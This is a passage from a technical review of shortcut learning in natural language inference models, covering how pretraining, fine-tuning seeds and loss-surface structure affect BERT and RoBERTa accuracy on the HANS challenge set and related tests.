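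The choice also depends on the particular features. The models seldom relied on sentence length, but they strongly preferred a rule about capital letters. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, explain such differences by how easily a feature can be extracted from the pretrained network. They train a classifier to detect the feature and measure its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the network's representations. If the classifier becomes accurate after few examples, the description is short and the feature is easy to extract. The quantity of interest is a ratio:

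$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{description length of the shortcut feature}}{\text{description length of the correct feature}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the correct feature is the easier one to extract. On HANS, a network may represent who visited whom but still make word overlap easier to extract.

Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets that ask whether a sentence is grammatical. In each, a shortcut such as sentence length accompanied the correct feature. They varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% and recorded the smallest share at which a model scored almost perfectly. The easier the correct feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the correct feature was clearly easier to extract, models learned it with no counterexamples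 at all. They point out that they haven't shown that ease of extraction is the cause. Testing that would require making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and checking whether the model then uses it more.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) makes a similar distinction for image models between how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network. It finds that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one.

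### Later work on feature preferences

Architecture and the kind of pretraining text can also change these preferences. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports results on Warstadt and colleagues' tasks from a competition to pretrain models on small amounts of text. Most entries preferred surface features, but ELC-BERT, a modified BERT architecture, had high positive scores on average and sometimes beat the much larger Llama 2. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on artificial formal languages before ordinary text. With 33% fewer tokens, it matched the loss of a model trained only on ordinary text and generalized better on linguistic tests.

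*CxMP* (2026) tested models throughout pretraining on pairs of sentences that differ in who did what. Biases such as always choosing the nearest noun were weak at first, then grew, then declined towards the end. The paper interprets this as models guessing at first, then picking up shallow habits, and only later becoming accurate. On this evidence, a moderate amount of pretraining could strengthen a shortcut that further pretraining weakens.

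Shared words still have some influence on recent models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that reuses its words but means something else. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the internal representation of the original was often closer to the sentence with shared words than to the paraphrase, at every depth of the network. Models trained specifically to represent meaning did much better when the sentences were about different things, but still did poorly when only a relation changed, such as when the subject and object were swapped. The study measured distances between representations, and a model may still answer correctly when asked about the sentences.

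### Pretraining or counterexamples

These results support two explanations of why stronger pretrained models do better on HANS. Tu and colleagues hold that pretraining helps a model generalize from the few counterexamples in MNLI. The work of Warstadt and Lovering fits the other explanation, that pretraining changes which rule the model tends to learn in the first place.

When the training data contain some counterexamples, both accounts predict that more pretraining raises HANS accuracy. When the data contain none, the rare-example account predicts that every model relies on the shortcut and scores about 50%, however good its pretraining, while the preference account predicts that a sufficiently pretrained model still gets many non-entailments right.

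Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a theorem about logistic regression that helps to see why the case without counterexamples is special. A small example gives the idea. Let *t* be +1 if the structure of the sentences supports entailment and −1 if it doesn't, and let *s* be +1 if the words overlap and −1 if they don't. The model answers "entailment" when

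$$w_t \, t + w_s \, s > 0$$

Without counterexamples, *t* and *s* agree on every training pair, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its value from pretraining. On a HANS non-entailment, *t* is −1 and *s* is +1, so the model's score is *w*ₛ − *w*ₜ. The model answers correctly only if pretraining gave structure (*s*) more weight than overlap (*t*). Once the training data include counterexamples, training can change the difference too. If the loss has a minimum and training reaches it, the initial weights no longer affect the result.

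Cohen-Wang and colleagues infer that pretraining helps with inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, but not with biases in that data. In one of their image experiments, they tinted pictures so that the colour predicted the label in training but not in the test. Pretrained models were no more accurate on this test than expected from the results of models trained from scratch, but they were much more accurate than expected when the test pictures were instead turned upside down.

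HANS doesn't fit this rule neatly. MNLI has counterexamples, so by this rule pretraining should help little, yet it helps a lot. One likely reason is that fine-tuning usually stops long before the model has fitted the counterexamples, so the pretrained weights still affect the result. HANS sentences also differ from MNLI sentences in more than their word overlap, and a deep network can change its features during fine-tuning, which the theorem doesn't cover.

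Three experiments vary both pretraining and the number of counterexamples:

| Experiment | What varies in pretraining | Counterexamples | Result with none or very few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues | 1 million to about 30 billion words | 0% to 1% | Surface rule up to 1 billion words, a linguistic leaning in RoBERTa-base |
| Lovering and colleagues | Type of pretrained model, ease of extracting each feature | 0% to 50% | Correct rule if its feature is easier to extract |
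| Tu and colleagues | No pretraining, BERT, RoBERTa | Full MNLI, then growing numbers removed | Most models near 50% on HANS |

Only Tu and colleagues used MNLI and HANS. Their result favours the rare-example account, although removing high-overlap non-entailments also made the shortcut more reliable. They note that RoBERTa-large lost slightly less accuracy than the other models as the counterexamples were removed. Either a stronger preference for structure or better use of the remaining counterexamples could explain this.

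The Warstadt and Tu experiments both used RoBERTa-base. It often follows the linguistic rule in artificial tasks without any counterexamples, but not on HANS. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In Warstadt and colleagues' data, the linguistic feature predicts every training label. In MNLI without counterexamples, few labels depend on who did what to whom, so training does little to teach a model to use that information. Comparing roles across two sentences is also harder than detecting an "-ing" verb.

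Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that a model's preference for one rule and the evidence needed to overturn it lie on the same scale. If so, the two accounts are compatible, and pretraining would steadily reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs, to zero for some features. For HANS, encoders up to RoBERTa-large apparently still needed some.

A more decisive experiment would take RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text and fine-tune them on versions of MNLI with all, some and none of the counterexamples. Word overlap would have to predict the label equally well in each version. If the models pretrained on the most text still got more HANS non-entailments right after fine-tuning without counterexamples, and did not lose accuracy on the entailments, the rare-example account could not explain their advantage.

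## Differences between runs with equal MNLI accuracy

In fine-tuning, a number called the random seed determines the random starting weights of the classifier on top of the pretrained network and the order of the training pairs. Runs that differ only in their seed usually end within about a point of each other on MNLI but can be far apart on HANS, so they form a vertical line on the plot. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, attribute such lines to underspecification, meaning that several features of the data allow high in-distribution accuracy and the training objective doesn't determine which of them a model will use.

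### One hundred runs of BERT-base

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, starting from the same pretrained weights and training for three epochs each time. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs in that set, and on 72% of the pairs the runs were either all right or all wrong.

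The same runs differed widely on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail.

| Non-entailment pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – prepositional phrases | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – relative clauses | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| – conjunctions | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
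| – passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

All 100 runs scored between 93% and 98% on the lexical-overlap entailments, so a run that scored 50 points higher than another on the non-entailments scored at most five points lower on the entailments. The better runs therefore did not just answer "non-entailment" more often on both kinds of example.

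The subsequence and constituent groups look much more stable, partly because their accuracy is close to zero. Measured in margin, the standard deviation is about 0.36 for lexical overlap and 0.19 for each of the other two groups. The overall HANS score shows little of the spread because the lexical-overlap non-entailments are a sixth of the test, so a range of 50 points there moves the overall score by about eight.

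The runs may agree on MNLI but not on HANS because MNLI contains only a few hundred counterexamples. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the seed matters most when the training set is small. MNLI is large, but its counterexamples are few enough to resemble a small training set, so the seed may strongly affect what a run learns from them.

### Changes from one checkpoint to the next

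HANS accuracy also fluctuates within a run. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned each of eight models ten times on MNLI and SNLI together, saving a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every 500 updates. BERT's MNLI accuracy changed smoothly during training, but its HANS accuracy fluctuated considerably, even when averaged over the ten runs. They plot a single run only for MNLI and for a challenge set about numbers. On the challenge set, accuracy could differ greatly between neighbouring checkpoints.

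Researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the best MNLI accuracy. Across checkpoints, accuracies on the two halves of the MNLI development set and on SNLI had rank correlations above 0.95 with each other but low correlations with accuracy on challenge sets. The best checkpoint for MNLI is therefore often not the best one for HANS.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a better choice of checkpoint would make the runs agree. They chose checkpoints by their accuracy on 80% of HANS and tested them on the other 20%. BERT-base's mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation between runs only fell from 1.57 to 1.51 points. Choosing checkpoints by MNLI accuracy lowers HANS accuracy by a few points, but it doesn't cause the differences between runs.

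### Why errors on HANS don't cancel out

A test with 30,000 pairs ought to give a stable average, since random changes on individual pairs should cancel out. They do so only if the pairs change independently. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a run gets pair *i* right and 0 otherwise. Over many runs, the variance of accuracy on *N* pairs is

$$\text{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\text{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

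The first term measures how much the result on each pair varies by itself. The second measures how much the results on different pairs vary together, and it is positive if runs that get one pair right tend to get others right too.

Suppose a template yields 1,000 pairs and each pair is classified correctly in half of all runs. Each *C*ᵢ has a variance of 0.25, so the first term is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025. If the pairs are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is the square root of this, or 1.6 points. If any two pairs instead have a correlation of 0.1, each covariance is 0.025. The 499,500 combinations of two pairs then make the second term about 0.025, a hundred times the first, and the standard deviation rises to 15.9 points. Doubling the number of pairs would halve the first term but leave the second almost unchanged.

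The results for swapped subjects and objects look like this second case. If the 1,000 pairs were independent, a mean of 19% would imply a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but McCoy and colleagues measured 17 points.

Zhou and colleagues estimated both terms for BERT-base. The table gives their square roots, in points of accuracy.

| Test set | Total standard deviation | First term alone | Second term alone |
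|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |

Multiplying the first term by the number of pairs gives the average variance of a single pair, which is about 0.03 on both test sets. Individual HANS pairs are therefore about as stable as individual MNLI pairs, and nearly all the extra variance comes from pairs that change together. An average correlation of only about 0.008 is enough to produce it, because HANS has some 450 million combinations of two pairs.

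The pairs that change together largely come from the same template. Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between pairs during training, with HANS in its original order, and found clear blocks that matched the templates. They found no such blocks in MNLI. Generating more sentences from the same templates would therefore do little to stabilize the score, but adding different templates should help. For this reason, they recommend more varied test sets and ask researchers to report both terms of the variance.

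### Separate regions of the loss surface

The formula doesn't explain why one run learns to use word order and another does not. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss surface, which gives the training loss for every setting of the network's weights, has many local minima that are equally good for MNLI. The seed would then determine which minimum a run reaches.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested a version of this idea on the same 100 models. For two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, they measured the MNLI loss at points along the straight line between them:

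$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If the loss rises along the line between two models, there is a barrier between them. The first comparison used the five best and the five worst runs on the lexical-overlap non-entailments. Models within each set were well connected, but lines from one set to the other tended to cross a barrier.

They then measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line connecting each pair of the 100 models. A clustering algorithm split the models into two groups using only these barriers, not HANS results.

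| Group | Runs | MNLI | Lexical-overlap non-entailments | Standard deviation of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

No run in the smaller group got more than about 16% of these non-entailments right. Juneja and colleagues describe its models as treating a sentence like an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger group also use shortcuts. They still get most of these pairs wrong, and they tend to do worse than the smaller group on non-entailments for the constituent shortcut. The two regions seem to differ in which shortcut their models rely on most.

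Group membership predicted HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did, which Juneja and colleagues measured to check whether the shortcut models simply sit in minima where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. They also followed runs on question paraphrases (QQP) to see whether longer training would move models from one group to the other. Some shortcut models near the boundary drifted towards the better group, but models near the centre of either group moved further in. They did not repeat this test on MNLI, but if the same holds there, longer fine-tuning would help some runs and not others.

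Several results limit how much this account explains:

- **Spread within the larger group.** From the means and standard deviations in the table, the split accounts for only about 30% of the variance between runs. Nearly all the rest lies inside the larger group.
- **MNLI accuracy.** The groups also differ by half a point on MNLI, which is 2.5 times the larger group's standard deviation. The smaller group may partly consist of generally worse runs. Juneja and colleagues reply that runs with higher MNLI accuracy tend to do worse on the constituent non-entailments, so general quality can't be the whole difference.
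- **Other training setups.** RoBERTa models did not form clear groups. The groups also mostly disappeared for BERT when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier first and the whole network afterwards. This changed the distribution of HANS scores only slightly, so much of the spread can exist without separate groups.
- **Curved paths.** Models from different groups can be connected by a curved path along which the MNLI loss stays nearly constant. The barriers only exist on straight lines.

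### Repeating the pretraining

All 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues start from one pretrained network. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining of BERT-base 25 times, each time with new initial weights and a new order of the text, then fine-tuned each network five times. Accuracy on the HANS non-entailments varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

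They also measured how often two fine-tuned models give the same answer.

| Test pairs | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS, all | 92.2 | 88.1 |
| HANS, non-entailment | 88.3 | 81.9 |

Sellam and colleagues point out that agreement drops more on HANS, but a new pretraining run increases disagreement by the same proportion, about 55%, on both MNLI (from 6.4% to 9.9%) and the HANS non-entailments (from 11.7% to 18.1%).

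This much disagreement on MNLI is normal for BERT models of any size. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained five sizes of BERT ten times each and fine-tuned every network five times. Two models from the same pretraining run disagreed on 7.2% of MNLI pairs for BERT-mini and 8.6% for BERT-large. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed on 10% to 11%. The standard deviation of MNLI accuracy was still only 0.2 to 0.3 points at every size, because the differences mostly cancelled out.

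*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares five pretraining runs of BERT-large, each fine-tuned 20 times. For HANS accuracy, the F statistic, which compares the variance between pretraining runs with the variance within them, was 4.95. If F is defined in the usual way, pretraining accounts for about a sixth of the variance and fine-tuning for the rest, though five pretraining runs give only a rough estimate. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy across the 100 models was 0.07. The paper concludes that a result on a test like HANS describes a particular trained model and not its architecture.

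### Placing the bend

With ten runs per model, HANS accuracy is still flat at first and then rises as MNLI accuracy increases. The means and standard deviations are from Zhou and colleagues. ELMo is an early method of pretraining word representations, and XLNet is a network similar to BERT with a different pretraining task.

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4 | 49.9 ± 0.2 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 79.8 | 50.1 ± 0.3 |
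| BERT-base | 84.7 | 62.3 ± 1.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 | 72.4 ± 1.8 |
| XLNet-base | 86.8 | 66.3 ± 1.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.6 | 72.5 ± 1.0 |
| XLNet-large | 89.5 | 75.8 ± 1.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 75.9 ± 1.0 |

The rise from 50% to over 70% is far larger than the spread between fine-tuning runs, so chance in fine-tuning did not create the bend, but it can shift where the bend appears. With the Lightning trainer of Bhargava and colleagues, BERT-base averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 4 points, so a single run could easily land between 61% and 77%. At 61%, BERT-base would seem to have just left the flat segment, and at 77% it would look as good as a RoBERTa model. Small differences between models are even less certain. The 1.1-point difference between BERT-large and RoBERTa-base in the same paper's HuggingFace results, from three runs each, could easily be noise.

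Averaging several runs can also hide a split between two groups of runs. Suppose every run scores either 50% or 80%, and better pretraining raises the share of high-scoring runs from 10% to 90%. The average rises smoothly from 53% to 77%, although no run scores between 50% and 80%. Research on emergent abilities has found such two-peaked results. The BERT-base groups found by Juneja and colleagues overlap too much with the rest of the scores to separate this cleanly, but that overlap is visible only in a plot of the individual runs.

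Pooling runs can also hide a trend. On images of tissue slides, Teney and colleagues found that training the last layer longer raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy for nearly every pretraining seed. When they plotted all the seeds together at a single training length, the points formed only a vertical line.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the spread in accuracy between runs and the size of the difference to be detected. The table assumes two models whose accuracies are roughly normally distributed with equal spread, a standard significance test at the 5% level, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

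| Accuracy compared | Standard deviation | Runs per model for a 10-point difference | Runs per model for a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS overall, BERT-base of Zhou and colleagues | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| HANS overall, BERT-base with the Lightning trainer | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Lexical-overlap non-entailments, BERT-base of McCoy and colleagues | 12 | 24 | 92 |

Ten to twelve runs per model are therefore a reasonable minimum for measuring overall HANS accuracy near the bend, and about 25 for measuring accuracy on a single non-entailment group. The usual three to five runs are enough only to detect large differences in overall accuracy.

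Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three fine-tuning runs of a language model with 35 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. With ten runs, the interval would extend from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimated standard deviation. The seed still had a larger effect in that study than any change to the data or training recipe.

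Some tests need fewer runs. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), runs with three different seeds mostly picked the same sentence of a pair as grammatical, and the few constructions where they differed more tended to have lower accuracy.

More fine-tuning runs cannot remove the effect of the pretraining seed. With *P* pretraining runs and *F* fine-tuning runs from each, the variance of the mean is

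$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{PF}$$

where σ_P² is the variance due to pretraining and σ_F² the variance due to fine-tuning. If pretraining accounts for a sixth of the total, 20 fine-tuning runs from one network reduce the variance to 21% of a single run's. Four runs from each of five networks reduce it to about 7%. A claim about one downloadable network needs only the fine-tuning runs, but a claim that larger models or more text improve HANS accuracy needs several pretraining runs of each kind.

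Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for such comparisons. It repeatedly samples pretraining seeds and test examples with replacement, averages over the fine-tuning runs of each seed, and recomputes the difference between two models. The spread of these differences gives a confidence interval. For HANS, it would make sense to sample whole templates instead of individual pairs, since pairs from the same template are far from independent.

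## What a higher HANS score shows about the shortcut

When a model's HANS accuracy rises after the flat stretch, the model is getting more of the non-entailment examples right. It may have stopped treating shared words as proof of entailment, or it may still do so but for fewer kinds of sentence. It may also have learned a cue that happens to work on the HANS templates. The overall score fits all three explanations, so telling them apart requires looking at accuracy on individual templates, results on other data with high word overlap, and the network's internals.

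### Uneven scores across templates

The BERT-base model of McCoy and colleagues got some templates partly right even on the flat segment. It rejected about half of the pairs like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" with the hypothesis "The doctor resigned". When the hypothesis was "The lawyer danced", which doesn't follow either, it rejected none. A model that handled conditionals correctly would reject both hypotheses, while one that had only learned not to infer the clause after "if" would reject only "The doctor resigned". McCoy and colleagues mention the possibility that a model follows a general shortcut but makes exceptions for special cases.

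*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports results on all thirty HANS templates for MT-NLG, a text-generating model with 530 billion parameters. The researchers prompted the model with 32 solved pairs from other HANS templates, without fine-tuning it on MNLI, and then shifted its predictions to offset its general bias toward one answer. The table compares constructions that occur with both labels.

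| Construction | BERT-base: entailment | BERT-base: non-entailment | MT-NLG: entailment | MT-NLG: non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passives | 100 | 0 | 75 | 95 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 77 | 39 | 46 | 99 |
| Clause after "because" or "if" | 100 | 50 | 79 | 81 |
| Main clause next to such a clause | 100 | 0 | 55 | 65 |
| Clause after "knew" or "said" | 99 | 22 | 82 | 80 |
| "Certainly" or "probably" | 100 | 8 | 93 | 70 |

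MT-NLG clearly distinguishes entailed from non-entailed passives, but it averages only 60% on main clauses next to "because" or "if". Across the lexical-overlap group, it gets 98% of the non-entailments and 64% of the entailments right. In the subsequence group, it gets 61% of the non-entailments and 84% of the entailments right. The model therefore leans towards "non-entailment" when the hypothesis rearranges the premise and towards "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats an unbroken run of words from it, which looks like a narrower shortcut.

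Later models also do best on HANS's lexical-overlap pairs, which rearrange words. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), DeBERTa-v3-base scored 89.7% on MNLI and 98.5% on these pairs. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4 with four prompting methods. GPT-4 scored at least 94% on both halves of the lexical-overlap pairs, but between 61% and 74% on the harder half of the subsequence pairs.

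Some subsequence errors may not come from the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some answered that Jerry had played the violin. MT-NLG scores lowest, at 26%, on similar sentences, such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" with the hypothesis "The managers heard the secretary".

A model can also score higher because it is familiar with the templates. Adding examples to MT-NLG's prompts raised accuracy substantially when they could include pairs from the template under test, but tended to lower it when they could not. This explanation applies less to models fine-tuned only on MNLI, because they see no HANS templates during fine-tuning.

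### Missing grammar

A low score could mean that the network lacks the grammar a template requires. McCoy and colleagues doubt this for swapped subjects and objects. Other work had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, and they think it unlikely that fine-tuning on the much smaller MNLI corpus removed this ability. The 100 later runs from the same pretrained weights support this view, since one reached 66% accuracy on swaps.

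On passives, however, none of those runs exceeded 4%. Min and colleagues found a similar pattern. Adding 1,215 pairs with subject and object swapped also raised accuracy from 41% to 89% on non-entailments with prepositional phrases, and from 2% to 50% on the "heard the secretary" template. Accuracy on passives hardly rose, and adding passive sentences instead left it at 1%.

However, missing grammatical information alone doesn't explain scores near zero. Being unable to tell two sentences apart by their grammar would not make a model answer "entailment" every time. The model must also be biased toward that answer when the words match. For passives, BERT may have both problems, with word overlap as the only evidence it can use.

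### Word overlap in ordinary NLI pairs

HANS covers only pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined the full range of word overlap. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI, tested them on SNLI, and grouped the SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words found in the premise.

| Share of words found in the premise | BERT: entailment | BERT: non-entailment | RoBERTa: entailment | RoBERTa: non-entailment |
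|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |

The models strongly prefer "entailment" only at complete overlap. A single new word can remove this preference, perhaps because that word often decides the label. For example, "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" doesn't entail the same sentence about two women. At low overlap, the models lean towards "non-entailment".

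RoBERTa's advantage over BERT on HANS hardly carries over to SNLI. In the same study, RoBERTa gets 48% of the HANS non-entailments right and BERT gets 29%, a difference of 19 points, compared with only four points on SNLI non-entailments with complete overlap. Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI has noisy labels, especially in rare groups like this one, which could hide part of a real improvement. Even so, the comparison suggests that some of RoBERTa's gain is specific to the kinds of sentence in HANS.

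Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, report a more favourable result. They selected MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. RoBERTa-large correctly classifies 93.6% of the non-entailments in this set, compared with 56.2% on HANS. For BERT-base, the figures are 82.5% and 12.9%. They conclude that low HANS scores partly reflect constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences with "probably". But their selection mixes pairs with complete overlap and pairs with nearly complete overlap, and the SNLI results show that this difference matters a great deal. The high MNLI scores may come mostly from pairs in which the hypothesis includes a word that is absent from the premise and gives away the label.

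Methods that raise HANS scores don't necessarily make a model rely less on overlap elsewhere. Rajaee and colleagues found that three such methods, including a product of experts and longer fine-tuning, left models' preference for "non-entailment" at low overlap about as strong as before.

The third method continues fine-tuning on about 66,000 MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model fails to learn or learns and then forgets. It raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 63.9% to 73.8%. Accuracy still reached 71.7% when the second stage left out the 782 non-entailments with complete overlap, so most of the second stage's benefit came from other pairs. This doesn't contradict the removal experiment of Tu and colleagues, because BERT had already trained on those 782 pairs in the first stage.

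### Paraphrases with swapped words

PAWS, the challenge set of question pairs with swapped words, shows whether the benefit of stronger pretraining extends to another task. It is not a direct test of a model trained on MNLI, because the models learn the paraphrase task from QQP. The comparison is between what the same pretrained network learns from two different corpora. These are the results of Tu and colleagues:

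| Model | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1 | 39.5 |

HANS accuracy rises by 27 points from the first row to the last, while PAWS accuracy stays between 36% and 43%. The contrast is even greater in Bandel and colleagues' experiments, where RoBERTa-large, after six epochs, gets 92.4% of the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS right but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS. Their best model, ELECTRA-large, gets 42.0% of the non-paraphrases right and scores 56.6% overall. These figures imply that about 28% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%, more than any of these models.

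Tu and colleagues attribute the weak results to longer, more complicated sentences and to too few counterexamples in QQP for such a difficult pattern. The edits are also subtler than in HANS, and a model has to learn which word swaps change the meaning. Swapping "poor" and "rich" changes the meaning of "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?", but swapping "study" and "job" in "study or job" does not.

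The gains on HANS may therefore be real despite poor results on PAWS, but those results make it unlikely that strong pretraining makes a model disregard word overlap in general. A model that can learn to use word order in one task may still rely on word overlap in another.

### Garbled words and the drift towards entailment

Bhargava and colleagues garbled words in MNLI pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence. The models had already trained on these pairs for four epochs. After the garbling, their answers shifted towards "entailment" instead of changing about equally for all three labels. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for four ways of altering the characters.

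| Damage | BERT: entailment | BERT: neutral | BERT: contradiction | RoBERTa: entailment | RoBERTa: neutral | RoBERTa: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | +18.2 | +13.8 | −28.9 | +11.9 | +0.8 | −8.4 |
| Substitution | +35.5 | +1.6 | −23.9 | +20.4 | +5.9 | −17.6 |
| Swap | +23.8 | −1.6 | −15.5 | +18.1 | +3.3 | −13.9 |
| Deletion | +31.7 | −11.2 | −10.3 | +18.4 | +5.8 | −16.3 |

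Bhargava and colleagues offer two connected explanations. The first is that models learn non-entailment slowly and from little evidence, so damaging the text most impairs their ability to recognize it. The second is that the damaged pairs still share some words, and a model may fall back on those when it can no longer detect anything subtler. RoBERTa-base also drifts toward "entailment", though less than BERT-base, even though its HANS accuracy is on the rising segment with both of their trainers. A model with a higher HANS score may thus still prefer "entailment" when it is unsure.

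It is less clear that this preference is the lexical-overlap shortcut. The damage reduces the number of matching words, and in the SNLI results less overlap makes "non-entailment" more likely, which is the opposite of the drift. Contradictions also often depend on one word, such as a negation or an antonym. If that word becomes unreadable, even a model that does not rely on overlap may be less likely to label the pair a contradiction.

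The selection of pairs is also a problem. If the models started with lower accuracy on the difficult entailments than on the difficult contradictions, random changes to their answers would tend to raise accuracy on the entailments and lower it on the contradictions. The published table gives only the changes, not the starting accuracies. Damaging shared and unshared words separately would help isolate the effect of overlap.

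### Word overlap inside the network

Overlap is useful information even for a perfect model. Joshi and colleagues describe such features with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Overlap has a high probability of necessity for entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with "teacher" makes the pair neutral. Overlap has a low probability of sufficiency, so a model should use it together with grammar. Giving up the shortcut therefore doesn't require the network to stop representing overlap.

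Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a simple classifier, called a probe, could tell from BERT's representation of a pair whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise (overlap). Their measure, compression, is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. Higher compression means overlap is easier to extract. Debiased focal loss and the product of experts below both used a very small BERT to identify the easy pairs.

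| BERT-base | Compression | HANS lexical-overlap non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.8 | 75.3 |

The models that do better on HANS represent overlap more clearly. Across eight models trained on MNLI, improvement on HANS correlated with how easily each of two overlap properties could be extracted (0.36 and 0.63). Eight models is a small sample, but the positive correlations are enough to rule out the simple explanation that a better model has erased the feature.

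A feature can also be present before it affects any decision. Rajaee and colleagues gave pretrained BERT a prompt to complete with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Without NLI training, it got 57.5% of the HANS entailments and 53.1% of the non-entailments right. After training on 32 examples, it averaged 98.3% and 3.3%. BERT scored only 42% on MNLI before this training, so its balanced answers were partly guesses. Still, the preference for "entailment" appeared during fine-tuning.

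Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which overlap didn't predict the label. They then tried to remove overlap from the model's representation by repeatedly finding and deleting the directions from which a linear classifier could detect it. After about 300 rounds, overlap was hard to detect, and accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments had dropped sharply. Deleting an artificial punctuation cue in the same way did little harm. This suggests that the model used overlap in its correct answers too, although 300 rounds of deletion may have removed other useful information.

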